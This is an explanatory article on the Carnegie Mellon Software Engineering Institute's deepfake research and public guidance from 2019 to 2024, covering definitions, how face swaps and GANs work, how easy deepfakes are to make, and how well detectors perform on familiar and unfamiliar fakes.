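# The Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute on deepfakes: research and public guidance

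## What is the SEI, and what has it published on deepfakes?

A deepfake is a believable image, audio recording or video of a person, generated or altered by a neural network (a program that learns its task from examples). The word joins "deep learning" and "fake" and goes back to a Reddit user who claimed in 2017 to have created the method. Criminals have since used deepfakes for fraud and extortion, propagandists in war, and hobbyists for fun. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was one of the bodies that took an early interest in them. Between 2019 and 2024 its staff studied how people make deepfakes, tested how well software can detect them, and advised security staff, government and the public. They published most of this work in 2022.

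### The institute and its CERT Division

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center, one of about forty in the United States. Universities and companies run these centers under contract to meet long-term needs that the government cannot meet as well with its own staff or ordinary contractors. The Department of Defense chose Carnegie Mellon as the SEI's host in November 1984 and has sponsored the institute ever since. The contract comes up for renewal every five years, most recently in June 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, which announced the renewal, describes the SEI as the only center of its kind that focuses on software engineering, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. Deepfakes are a small part of its work, and it is far better known for the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for judging how well an organization manages its software projects.

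The deepfake work came mainly from the SEI's CERT Division. CERT originally stood for "computer emergency response team". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, established the first such team at the SEI in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted the early internet. The division that grew around that team researches software flaws and works with vendors to fix them before the details become public. According to IT World Canada (2022), its partners include government, industry, law enforcement and universities.

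Thomas Scanlon, who then managed CERT's data science group, said in 2022 that the SEI's deepfake research was partly meant to protect people from the security and privacy problems that deepfakes cause. An SEI blog post from March of that year, which IT World Canada quoted, focused more on defence. According to the post, establishing whether a video is authentic "can be an urgent priority" when national security is at stake, and off-the-shelf software had enabled "relatively low-budget adversaries" to make convincing fakes.

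Dealing with deepfakes is also close to what security staff already do. A cloned voice that asks for a bank transfer serves the same purpose as a forged email. *Deepfakes 101* (Scanlon and Gallagher, 2022) begins its examples of malicious use with fraudsters who used deepfake audio to persuade a chief executive to wire $243,000. It also warns anyone in a cybersecurity role to expect questions about the technology from their own organisation.

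### The record from 2019 to 2024

The earliest item is an episode of the SEI's Cyber Talk series from 30 August 2019, in which Rotem Guttman and Zach Kurtz explained what deepfakes are and what the techniques of the day could produce. In its summary, the Software Engineering Institute (2019) described two levels of difficulty. In the simpler method, an actor performs a scene and the forger replaces the actor's face with someone else's. More advanced methods reproduce a person's movements, voice and expressions, so that the person seems to say or do something they never did. Guttman and Kurtz also discussed the technology's limits and forecast how it might advance. The talk began with the basics, so it was presumably meant for newcomers.

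The March 2022 blog post began the SEI's busiest period of publishing on deepfakes. Besides the point about national security, it noted that once people know deepfakes are possible, a person caught on genuine footage can dismiss it as a deepfake. The post called this advantage by its established name, the "liar's dividend".

A podcast followed on 28 July 2022, featuring Shannon Gallagher, a data scientist in the CERT Division, and Dominic Ross, who led the SEI's multimedia team. The Software Engineering Institute (2022) described the conversation as covering the problems that deepfakes pose for individuals and organisations, and its recent research into how deepfakes are created, how they can be detected and how much of a threat they pose. The pairing was sensible, since a convincing deepfake usually needs film craft as well as machine learning.

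Gallagher and Ross also gave a webcast, *What are deepfakes, and how can we detect them?* (2022), which began and ended with a game in which viewers had to pick the one deepfake out of three pictures. In between, they showed what a video editor looks for in a fake, and then argued that people alone cannot check the amount of video that reaches the internet each day. The webcast taught a general audience, but it also introduced the SEI's own prototype, the Deepfake Detection Pipeline (DDP), a system for preparing data and training and testing detection software in a repeatable way. *A Statistical Framework for Deepfake Detection* (Gallagher, Ross and colleagues, 2022), a much shorter and more technical deck, names the team behind the prototype, listing Jeffrey Mellon and Catherine Bernaciak as the other two authors.

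The largest event was Deepfakes Day 2022, an online seminar that the CERT Division organised for the public. Scanlon and Gallagher gave the opening talk, an introduction for people who might have to deal with deepfakes at work. The seminar was also a way to find partners. Their closing list of steps for organisations ended with "Contact the SEI!", and the next slide invited viewers to collaborate with the institute on a new project. Gallagher's slide deck *Machine Learning for Deepfake Detection* (2022) is probably from the same day. It doesn't include the name of an event, but Gallagher opens by referring to an earlier talk on why detectors are necessary and ends the main part by handing over to Bernaciak for a demonstration.

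Scanlon presented much of the introductory material at the 2022 Security Congress of (ISC)², an association that certifies cybersecurity professionals. The talk, *Are Deepfakes Really a Security Threat?* (Scanlon, 2022), covered the danger to individuals and then the ways a deepfake can harm an organisation, such as fake contracts, fraudulent announcements and "fake virtual employees". Infosecurity Magazine, which covered the session, reported Scanlon's account of impostors who had already used video deepfakes in remote job interviews, hoping to get inside a company's systems and steal data.

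By October 2024 Scanlon was a principal researcher at the SEI and also taught at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College. Carnegie Mellon University's *How to Spot AI Deepfakes that Spread Election Misinformation* set out his advice to American voters for the presidential election. The worry was more about timing than about a grand forgery. A fake video on election day, in which poll workers say that an open polling station has closed, could keep people from voting before anyone had time to correct it. The article came from the university's press office and mixes Scanlon's views with those of several Heinz College staff who do not speak for the SEI.

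Most of this record is slides, which are weaker evidence than a research paper. A slide gives a result in a line or a small table and leaves the speaker to explain the method. Gallagher and colleagues labelled their own figures "preliminary". Some numbers are only illustrative, such as the amount of video uploaded each day, which three decks from 2022 give as more than 100,000, more than 500,000 and more than 700,000 hours, the last for YouTube alone. These can all be true as lower limits, but none has a source beside it.

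Every deck also carries a legal notice. The Department of Defense funded the work, and each deck is marked for unlimited public release, but the opinions are the authors' own and should not be taken as official government policy unless another document designates them as such. The notice also disclaims any warranty, and in four of the five decks it adds that mentioning a product does not necessarily mean the SEI endorses it. The safeguards Scanlon recommends are therefore expert advice from a defence-funded institute, and no one in government is under an order to follow them.

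### Neural networks and training

The SEI's definitions of a deepfake are all in terms of machine learning, and those from 2022 specifically mention neural networks. Gallagher explained the idea through detection, which makes it easier to follow.

A computer stores each pixel of a picture as three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. A still image 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high is therefore three million numbers, and a video of the same size has that many for every frame. A detector is a mathematical function that takes all these numbers, *X*, and returns one number between 0 and 1, where 0 means real and 1 means fake. An output of 0.96 represents 96 per cent confidence that the picture is a deepfake.

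The program turns its input into an output using a set of adjustable values called parameters, which Gallagher wrote as *θ*. In the simplest version, which statisticians call logistic regression, the program multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A neural network repeats similar small calculations in layers, with each layer working on the output of the one before. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" layers, and a network with many of them is called "deep". Gallagher and Ross described the hidden layers as the place where the machine extracts a fake's digital fingerprints. The network has to find these fingerprints itself because nobody specifies them in advance.

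It finds them through training. The researchers collect pictures that they already know to be real or fake and label each one. The network starts with poor parameters and makes poor guesses. A formula, the loss function, scores how far each guess lies from the label, and the training software adjusts the parameters to bring the total score down. Gallagher's preferred loss function was binary cross-entropy:

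L(y, ŷ) = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

*y* is the true label and *ŷ* ("y-hat") is the network's estimate. For a fake picture, *y* is 1, so the second half of the formula is zero and the loss is −log ŷ. With natural logarithms, an estimate of 0.96 gives a loss of about 0.04, while an estimate of 0.04, which is confidently wrong, gives a loss of about 3.2. Training searches for the values of *θ* that minimize the sum of these losses over all the labelled pictures.

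A network can reach a low loss on its training pictures by fitting their peculiarities, without learning anything that holds for other pictures. Statisticians call this overfitting. Gallagher recommended the usual safeguard of keeping some labelled pictures out of training and testing the network on those. The networks that make deepfakes also learn by adjusting parameters to reduce a loss, but they output a picture or a sound instead of a label.

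### Two definitions of a deepfake

The SEI's staff used more than one definition of "deepfake". In the webcast, Gallagher and Ross took theirs from a 2020 survey of the field by the computer scientists Yisroel Mirsky and Wenke Lee: "Believable media generated by a deep neural network". At Deepfakes Day, Scanlon and Gallagher used CERT's definition, which is a media file, typically video, images or speech, that represents a human subject and has been "modified deceptively using deep neural networks to alter a person's identity".

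The two definitions still differ in scope. Mirsky and Lee's covers anything believable generated by a deep neural network, including a landscape or a cat. The creator's motive doesn't matter, so a parody labeled as such still counts as a deepfake. CERT's definition is narrower. The file must include a person, someone must have modified it to deceive, and the change must affect who the person appears to be. A face swap in a fraudulent video call fits this definition well. Both definitions exclude ordinary photo editing, and Scanlon and Gallagher remarked on the same slide that making a deepfake is not the same as using Photoshop.

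Read literally, CERT's definition excludes portraits of invented people, because such a portrait is not a modified version of anything and shows no real person whose identity a forger could alter. Yet two slides after giving the definition in their talk, Scanlon and Gallagher listed "synthetic" as one of the four main types of deepfake, alongside face swaps, lip syncing and puppeteering. Early in the talk, they had shown the website This Person Does Not Exist, which displays portraits generated by a neural network. Infosecurity Magazine also reported that Scanlon's examples of deepfakes included the creation of people who do not exist.

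Lip syncing also fits awkwardly, although neither speaker raised the point. Suppose a forger changes the mouth movements in a video of a president to match a false speech. The forger wants viewers to see the same president and intends to change only what the president appears to say.

CERT's definition requires a human subject, which usefully limits the word to the cases that people worry about. But its conditions on modification and identity are too strict to fit the SEI's own practice. Gallagher's data for training detectors included collections of invented portraits, so the research used a broader meaning than the one on the slide. The institute had used the word more broadly still in 2019, when its summary of the Guttman and Kurtz talk applied "deepfake" to machine-written essays. A better name for that whole field is synthetic media, which covers any text, image, audio or video that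 AI has produced or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

Deception brings in a second set of terms. Scanlon and Gallagher took them from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps to protect the country's computer networks, and gave an example of each:

- Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm. The example was the story that Betsy Ross sewed the first American flag.
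- Disinformation is false information that someone has created deliberately to mislead or do harm. The example was Operation INFEKTION, the Soviet campaign that blamed the United States for creating the AIDS virus.
- Malinformation starts from something true and takes it out of context on purpose, in order to mislead or harm. The example was the advertising claim that 80 per cent of dentists recommend Colgate.

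Scanlon and Gallagher quoted the agency as defining misinformation, disinformation and malinformation together as activities "intended to cause chaos, confusion, and division", but that cannot be right for misinformation if the people who share it mean no harm. On their next slide, they observed that disinformation and malinformation often spread as misinformation, which partly explains the overlap. For example, one person may forge a video on purpose, and thousands may pass it on because they believe it.

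Scanlon and Gallagher classed deepfakes as disinformation, or as an ingredient of it, for example when a false online profile uses an invented face. Infosecurity Magazine reported from the Security Congress that Scanlon saw deepfakes as part of a wider trend of "malinformation", but Scanlon used the term "disinformation" in the slides for that talk. "Disinformation" fits better because a deepfake shows something that did not happen. A typical case of malinformation is genuine footage with a misleading caption, which even a perfect deepfake detector would pass as real.

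## How are deepfakes made, and how hard did the SEI find it?

Scanlon and Gallagher listed four types of deepfake, which differ in how much of the original footage the forger keeps. In a face swap, one person's face replaces another's, while the body, setting and performance stay the same. In lip syncing, the forger alters only the mouth to match new speech. Puppeteering transfers a performer's expressions and head movements, and sometimes whole-body movements, to a picture of someone else. For a synthetic face, a neural network generates an image of a person who does not exist, so there is no original footage.

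Scanlon and Gallagher also borrowed two broader terms from Mirsky and Lee's *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020). A replacement puts one person's face or body in place of another's, and the face swap is the most popular example. In a reenactment, one person controls another's expression, mouth, gaze, pose or body, as in lip syncing and puppeteering. Mirsky and Lee left synthetic faces out of their survey because they saw no clear attack goal in them. The SEI's speakers had a reason to include them because they were also warning about fake dating profiles and LinkedIn accounts.

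### Extraction

Scanlon divided the making of a deepfake into extraction, training and generation, steps that best describe a face swap. The forger starts with footage of two people, one whose face will appear and one whose face will be covered. Software splits the videos into frames, finds the face in each frame and lines the faces up. It then resizes the cropped faces, puts their pixel values on a common scale and adds altered copies to give the network more varied training images.

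Scanlon warned that training may take thousands of images, but said a few video clips can replace them. A minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames, although many will be nearly identical. Mirsky and Lee put the number at 2,000 to 5,000 portraits for DeepFaceLab, a popular free face-swapping program, and two similar tools. Collecting that many images is not hard when the target is a politician or chief executive who often appears on camera.

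### The face-swap autoencoder

The network that learns from these faces is an autoencoder. Its encoder, E, compresses a picture into a short code, and its decoder, D, rebuilds the picture from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original picture, x, and the rebuilt one, D(E(x)). Nobody has to label the pictures as real or fake, because the network only learns to reproduce each one.

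The Reddit user's original method, on which DeepFaceLab and similar programs build, has one encoder and two decoders. Call the person whose face the forger wants to show A, and the person in the existing footage B. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

Σ ‖x − D_A(E(x))‖ over pictures of A + Σ ‖x − D_B(E(x))‖ over pictures of B

The double bars stand for the size of the difference between two pictures. *FakeTracer* (2023) describes how the software alternates between the two people until the rebuilt faces look good enough. To make the swap, the forger encodes a frame of B but decodes it with A's decoder, which gives D_A(E(x_B)). The result is A's face with B's expression and angle to the camera.

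This works because the code is too short to hold the whole picture. A's decoder produces only pictures of A, so its parameters can store whatever stays the same about A, such as the shape of the nose. The code then only has to carry what varies between pictures of A, mainly expression and pose. The same is true of B. Since one encoder handles both people, a picture of B smiling and looking left gets much the same code as a picture of A smiling and looking left, and A's decoder turns that code into a picture of A with that expression and pose.

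*Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) calls this account "heuristic", a fair caution because nothing in the formula checks identity. Traces of the wrong person can appear in the output, which Mirsky and Lee call identity leakage, and some later tools change the training to reduce it. The method is also laborious because the forger must train it separately for each pair of people (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, 2026).

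In the generation stage, the software repeats the swap for every frame of B's footage, then warps each new face to fit the old one's position and blends it into the picture.

### Generative adversarial networks

The other common technique on Scanlon's slides was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator, against each other. Scanlon compared them to a forger and a detective, and noted that GANs are often used to make synthetic faces.

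Gallagher set out the training in rounds. In round 0, the generator, G, turns lists of random numbers, Z, into a first batch of fakes. In round 1, the discriminator, D (no longer a decoder), receives real pictures, X, with the label 0 and the fakes, G(Z), with the label 1. It trains like any other detector, by minimising its total classification error:

Σ L(0, D(X)) + Σ L(1, D(G(Z)))

Then comes the generator's turn. The discriminator stays fixed, and the training software adjusts the generator to minimise

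Σ L(0, D(G(Z)))

The fakes are now labeled 0, meaning real, so the generator's loss is low when the discriminator classifies them as real. A fake that scores 0.96, for example, adds very little to the discriminator's loss but a lot to the generator's, so training adjusts the generator's parameters to lower the score. In the next round, the discriminator trains on the improved fakes, and the cycle repeats.

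After training, the forger discards the discriminator and keeps the generator. A basic GAN starts from random numbers, so the forger can't choose whose face comes out. This is fine for a fake profile but doesn't work for impersonating a particular person. Forgers can also combine the two techniques. DeepFaceLab, for example, has optional adversarial training to improve a swapped face.

### Post-processing and the Zelensky deepfake

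Gallagher and Ross titled one slide of their webcast "The Art vs the Algorithm". Ross, head of the SEI's multimedia team, presumably covered the art, which consisted of four jobs that a film editor does by hand or with ordinary editing software. Isolation separates a face or figure from its background. Colour correction matches its tones to the rest of the shot. Motion tracking follows the movement in the footage so that an added element moves with it. Compositing combines the layers into one picture.

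The examples on these slides were not deepfakes. Gallagher and Ross labelled them as made without a neural network and separate from the SEI's active research, so they show an editor's methods but not how much those methods improve a deepfake. Scanlon and Gallagher noted in a footnote to their talk that high-quality deepfakes "often require significant non-AI/ML post-processing". Hand-finished deepfakes are also more likely to cause real damage, according to an article in Scientific American, partly because careful editing can remove the flaws that detectors rely on.

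Gallagher and Ross's main example was a deepfake of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. It appeared on the hacked website of the television network Ukrayina 24. According to a caption in Salon's *Deepfake videos are so convincing — and so easy to make* (2023), the fake Zelensky called on his soldiers to lay down their weapons.

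The webcast first showed the video under the question "Why does this look bad?", then went through the four editing jobs, and then showed the video again with the words "Not photorealistic for a reason". The slides include no explanation of the reason. Their order suggests that the forger had skipped the finishing work or done it badly, and the list of telltale features that followed began with blending and colour. "For a reason" could also mean that the forger didn't need a perfect picture, since a hacked news site lends a video some credibility, but nothing else in the slides supports that reading.

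### The SEI's verdict in 2022

Scanlon and Gallagher concluded that a forger no longer needed to be a data scientist, because some tools required little or no programming. Free programs such as Faceswap and DeepFaceLab were easy to use, and users could treat the deep learning inside them as a "black box". The good news, they said, was that even a poor deepfake still took considerable time and processing power on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks. But well-funded actors could afford to make much better ones, particularly against high-value targets.

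Neither speaker said how many hours or dollars "considerable" meant. Gallagher's own slides, however, warned that deepfake apps run at the "push of a button". Both statements can be true, because phone apps such as ZAO and Reface worked immediately but were built for entertainment and offered only fixed audio, such as songs and film dialogue. It was harder to make a particular person say whatever the user wanted.

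Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, tested that harder job. They gave 39 volunteers with no direct experience of making deepfakes three hour-long videos of a colleague named Kevin, and a six-second clip of someone else speaking the sentence Kevin was to say. The volunteers had two hours and could use any tool they liked. Nine (23.1 per cent) produced a complete fake with both picture and voice. The researchers then invited the same people back and gave them specific tools and tutorials. This time 17 of the 29 who returned (58.6 per cent) succeeded. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but finding the right tool had also been the biggest difficulty in the pilot sessions.

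Human examiners flagged all of the volunteers' deepfakes as fake or suspicious, and detection software flagged 80 per cent. The SEI was therefore right that a convincing deepfake was beyond most amateurs, but it somewhat overstated the difficulty of making a bad one, which took many of the volunteers less than an afternoon. The volunteers came from a university mailing list and had all taken some computing or visual effects courses, so the general public would probably have done worse.

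### Data, time and skill in 2026

Making a deepfake no longer requires thousands of images. Researchers had found ways around this before the SEI's talks, and Mirsky and Lee's survey lists face-swapping models from as early as 2018 that needed no new training on either person. In later versions described by Li and colleagues, a face-recognition network already trained on many people turns a picture of A into a set of numbers describing A's identity. The generator combines these with the pose and expression from B's frame. One picture of A can be enough, and some versions are small enough to run on phones. The SEI's figures described the free tools that a forger was likely to download in 2022, and those tools lagged behind the research.

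The best face swaps now come from diffusion models, which are missing from the SEI's slides. In training, software adds random noise to pictures in small steps, and a network learns to reverse the process. To create a picture, the network starts from noise and removes it bit by bit, guided by a photograph, a recording or a written description.

Talking portraits need equally little material. *Real-Time Generation of Streamable Talking Portrait Video with Reference-Guided Deep Compression VAEs* (2026) presents a model that generates video from a speech recording and as little as one picture, at 42 frames a second on a single GPU. This is faster than the frame rate of ordinary video, so in principle the model could run during a live call. It also produces the head movements, hair and shadows that an editor might once have had to fix.

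More footage still helps. *Avatar V* (2026) notes that a model can get a person's talking rhythm and habitual expressions only from video, because a single image doesn't show them. A colleague or spouse might notice that these are missing even if a stranger doesn't.

Tewari (2026) says in *Are Deepfakes Easy to Make in 2026?* that a "usable" voice clone takes about three seconds of audio. Tewari was writing for DuckDuckGoose, which sells deepfake detection and gains from alarming figures, and a usable clone may not stay convincing through a long conversation. Tewari also says that an ordinary person can make a deepfake within minutes, and that a fully synthetic clip takes only a text prompt in a browser. This removes the need to choose and then debug a tool, which is where Mehta and colleagues' pilot volunteers got stuck. The user doesn't need a powerful computer either if the service runs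 the model. A well-funded forger still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than in 2022.

### Beyond faces

The SEI's other good news in 2022 was that deepfakes were "principally only face swaps and facial reenactments". Scanlon and Gallagher added that these were good enough for a forger who could find a lookalike, and that the technology would eventually expand beyond faces. The lookalike matters because a face swap changes only the face, leaving the performer's own build and hair in the video.

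The statement was a reasonable description of video in 2022. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (2022) also called face swaps the most common kind of deepfake. But the statement left out cloned voices, which Scanlon and Gallagher's own fraud examples included. Researchers could also already make a person in a video appear to dance. By January 2024, according to *SoK* (2024), wholly generated fakes had become more popular than blended faces.

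The prediction has come true. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reviews cases that journalists and fact-checkers sent to WITNESS, a human rights organisation. It reports a sharp rise in suspected AI video after the release of Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, which generate whole scenes with matching speech and movement. One case was a video of a fake news anchor discussing a referendum in Ecuador, with camera movements and consistent lighting. Another was a set of clips, supposedly from security cameras, of Israeli strikes on Iranian military sites. The clips showed signs of AI generation or editing.

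A fake air strike with no people in it is synthetic media but not a deepfake by CERT's definition. Even in fakes of people, the face is no longer always the main concern. Wojciak and anlen called audio the most prevalent form of AI manipulation, and many of their cases were supposedly leaked phone calls or voice messages from politicians, which have no face to examine. These cases may not be typical of what circulates, because fact-checkers send WITNESS the ones they can't settle themselves.

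## How well can software detect deepfakes?

The SEI wanted automatic detectors because, as Gallagher and Ross argued, experts cannot check all the video that people upload. Watching 100,000 hours of video a day, the lowest of the SEI's three upload figures, would take 12,500 people eight hours each. Gallagher also thought it "logical" that machine learning, which is used to make deepfakes, could detect them. That argument is weaker, since a good enough generator might leave nothing for a detector to find.

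For now, deepfakes leave plenty of traces that software can look for. Scanlon and Gallagher listed seven kinds, taken from Mirsky and Lee's survey. Some show up in a single frame, such as a badly blended edge, a face lit differently from its background, or a pattern of noise that doesn't match a real camera sensor. Others appear only over time, when the face may flicker or have no visible pulse, or the lips may fail to close on a "b", "p" or "m". A programmer can write a separate test for each of these, but the neural network in the SEI's prototype had to find traces on its own.

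### The Deepfake Detection Pipeline

Gallagher and colleagues saw "no shortage of methods" for detecting deepfakes, but results were hard to reproduce because video comes in many formats, software libraries keep changing, and code written for one dataset often fails on another. Their solution was the DDP, which they described as "reproducible, portable, and modular". It runs on Juneberry, the SEI's publicly accessible software for machine learning experiments.

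Gallagher divided the process into four steps. The first is to gather pictures and videos already labelled real or fake. Problems with ethics, ownership and access make this difficult, and Gallagher estimated that only about a dozen datasets were in effective public use.

The second step prepares the data, much as a forger prepares faces for a swap. The software can find faces by looking for typical patterns of light and dark, by tracing edges, or with a separate neural network. After aligning the faces, it subtracts the average to make their differences stand out. It also masks parts of the picture that might mislead the network. The altered copies are meant to teach the network to recognise a deepfake even when it is rotated, enlarged or off-centre.

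In the third step, the researchers take a network already trained on other pictures and continue its training on real and fake faces. This fine-tuning takes much less data than training a new network. The loss is binary cross-entropy, as before. In the last step, they test the network on data not used in training.

*SoK*, which reviewed 51 detectors from 2019 to 2023, describes a very similar sequence as common to all of them, so none of these steps was new. The DDP offered a way to run the same test many times with different data, and the SEI got its main result by doing that.

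### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar fakes

The SEI team fine-tuned a ResNet, a widely used image-recognition network, separately on each of five datasets and tested each detector on all five. Celeb-DF contains face swaps of celebrities. The three StyleGAN sets contain portraits of invented people, and StyleGAN3-t and StyleGAN3-r come from two versions of the same generator. "DFDC Pt. 0" is part of the dataset for the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition for which Facebook filmed paid actors and swapped their faces. The figures below, from Gallagher's slides, are percentages of correct answers.

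| Trained on | Tested on StyleGAN2 | Tested on StyleGAN3-t | Tested on StyleGAN3-r | Tested on Celeb-DF v1 | Tested on DFDC Pt. 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 98.7 | 52.9 | 48.4 | 24.1 | 57.4 |
| StyleGAN3-t | 69.7 | 96.7 | 84.0 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| StyleGAN3-r | 68.0 | 89.0 | 97.2 | 16.9 | 7.0 |
| Celeb-DF v1 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 99.1 | 51.2 |
| DFDC Pt. 0 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 68.1 | 88.7 |

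The detectors average about 96 per cent on the kind of data they were trained on and about 48 per cent on the other four kinds. The second average drops to 44 per cent without the two scores from the StyleGAN3 sets, which are closely related. Gallagher described the best models' performance as "Great", with a footnote that read "In controlled scenarios".

The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A new generator leaves different traces, and the framing and lighting can also differ. A StyleGAN image is a still portrait, while a frame from the Challenge may show someone standing in a badly lit room.

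The second kind of change matters because of what Gallagher called spurious features, which are coincidences in the training data that the network mistakes for signs of forgery. If all the fakes in a dataset were saved at lower quality than the real pictures, a network could reach a low loss just by recognising the compression. Testing it on held-out pictures from the same dataset wouldn't expose the mistake, because those pictures share the coincidence. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem with GenImage, a benchmark of millions of generated images. Later analysis showed that differences in compression and resolution had distorted its results.

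Gallagher's remedies were masking and standardisation (the aligning and averaging in the second step). The slides don't specify which of these the team applied to the detectors in the table, but if it applied both, they were not enough.

### Scores far below 50 per cent

Random guessing would get about half the answers right, so scores of 7.0 and 16.7 are unexpectedly low. The slides include neither an explanation nor the share of fakes in each test set, so what follows is inference.

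The most likely explanation is that some detectors gave nearly the same answer every time. If 93 per cent of the faces in a test set are fake and a detector labels every face real, it scores 7 per cent. Fakes made up 83.9 per cent of the Challenge's training set, according to Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*. The organisers released that set in 50 numbered parts, according to *Deepfakes Detection with Automatic Face Weighting* (2020), and the share of fakes in the first part could well differ from the share in the whole set.

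Other numbers in the table are consistent with this. Both StyleGAN3 detectors score exactly 7.0 on the Challenge data. On all three StyleGAN sets, the Celeb-DF detector scores about 44 and the Challenge detector about 57, roughly what two programs would score if one always answered "real" and the other always "fake". Detectors also tend to err by calling fakes real. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) describes a detector that still recognised real videos from other datasets but missed fakes from unfamiliar generators, because it had learned only the traces of three particular generators.

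If this explanation is right, the Challenge detector's score of 88.7 per cent on its own data is unimpressive, because a program that answered "fake" every time would have scored 93 per cent. But a detector can also tend to label real pictures as fake and fakes as real, if the feature it learned to associate with fakes is more common in the real pictures of another dataset. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing the proportion of fakes in the test data, or having separate scores for real and fake pictures.

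### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Scanlon and Gallagher also cited the competition itself, a much larger test that ran from December 2019 to March 2020 and drew 2,114 participants and more than 35,000 models. According to their slide, which Scanlon also used at the Security Congress, the best model's detection rate was about 82 per cent on Facebook's collection, but about 65 per cent when "the same algorithm" was tested on deepfakes it had not seen before.

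According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the top model on the public test data reached 82.56 per cent accuracy. The eventual winner, a different model by Selim Seferbekov, ranked fourth on those data and reached 65.18 per cent on a secret "black box" set of 10,000 videos. Both figures measure accuracy across real and fake videos together, not the share of deepfakes caught.

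Dolhansky and colleagues' paper doesn't report either percentage, but it contains a better comparison. The organisers ranked entries by log loss, the average binary cross-entropy per video. Half of the black-box videos came from footage filmed for the Challenge, with people who were not in the training data, and half came from the internet. Seferbekov's model had a loss of 0.20 on the Challenge's videos and 0.66 on those from the internet. A program that answered 0.5 for every video would get 0.69. The model did as well as if it had given the correct label a probability of 0.82 for every Challenge video and 0.52 for every internet video.

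A single model did get much worse on unfamiliar material, as the SEI said in its slide, but log loss somewhat exaggerates the failure because a few confident mistakes can greatly raise the average. The area under the curve (AUC) is less sensitive to such mistakes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best models reached 0.734 on the internet videos, which makes their scores useful for flagging possible fakes but not for deciding whether a video is real.

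### False positives and rare fakes

Gallagher and Ross defined a false positive as a real image the detector classifies as fake, and a false negative as a fake it classifies as real. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, which hides a serious problem when fakes are rare.

If 0.1 per cent of a million clips are fake, there are 1,000 fakes and 999,000 real clips. A detector that is right 96 per cent of the time on both kinds, about the SEI's average under the best conditions, would catch 960 of the fakes and miss 40. It would also wrongly flag 4 per cent of the real clips, or 39,960. Of its roughly 40,900 flags, about one in 43 would be correct.

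Dolhansky and colleagues thought the true share of deepfakes might be below one in a million, which would make things far worse. They proposed adjusting precision, the share of flags that are correct, to allow for this:

wP = TP / (TP + α·FP)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives in a test. The factor α is the number of real videos per fake in ordinary traffic divided by the number per fake in the test. If half the test videos are fake and ordinary traffic has 999 real videos for each fake, α is 999, and a precision of 96 per cent in the test falls to about 2.3 per cent in use.

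An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before a video is flagged, but more fakes then get through. When Seferbekov's model was set to catch a tenth of the fakes among the Challenge's internet videos, 98 per cent of its flags were correct. When it was set to catch nine-tenths, only 54 per cent were correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from flagging at random, because half the videos were fake.

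This weakens the SEI's case for detectors, which rested on the large number of daily uploads, because false positives do the most damage when a detector screens everything. Still, 40,900 clips are far fewer to check than a million. The detector's flags are also much more reliable when someone already has a reason to suspect the clips. If half the clips sent for checking are fake, 96 per cent of the same detector's flags are correct.

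A detector's score is easy to misread. A high score, such as the 96 per cent in Gallagher's example, means little if the clip is unlike the detector's training data. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes an experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists sometimes relied too heavily on detectors, especially when the result agreed with their first instinct.

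### Should researchers release their detectors?

A GAN's generator improves by training against a detector, and Gallagher and Ross warned that adversaries could likewise use the SEI's results to make better fakes. Gallagher called this "the GAN problem", in which one side builds a generator, the other builds a detector, and each learns from the other's latest version. Scanlon and Gallagher expected a "never-ending battle", like the one between malware and anti-virus software.

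Gallagher and colleagues therefore asked "Should we release detectors?" and left the question open. They describe Juneberry as public in their slides, but don't describe the DDP or the detectors trained with it that way. Keeping a detector secret prevents outsiders from checking it, and the SEI had itself complained about results that nobody could reproduce.

Others have mostly published their tools. The Challenge's organisers asked three universities to attack the winning models, and helped the winners release their code. DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme, which Scanlon had included in his survey of detection work, ended in September 2024. Many of the tools from it and an earlier programme are now in an open repository, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). Researchers guard test data more closely, often giving access only to people who can show a research purpose.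 Releasing tools while restricting test data seems a sensible compromise. In the SEI's table, detectors failed on unfamiliar fakes that nobody had designed to fool them, so ordinary changes in the generators were already a bigger problem than leaks.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, announced that none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. One of them, trained on celebrity faces, did significantly worse on people who were not famous. The announcement was based on *SoK*, whose detectors date from 2023 or earlier, so its results are more informative about the period of the SEI's work than about 2025. CSIRO recommended combining several detectors and using more varied data, both of which Gallagher and colleagues had listed as next steps in 2022.

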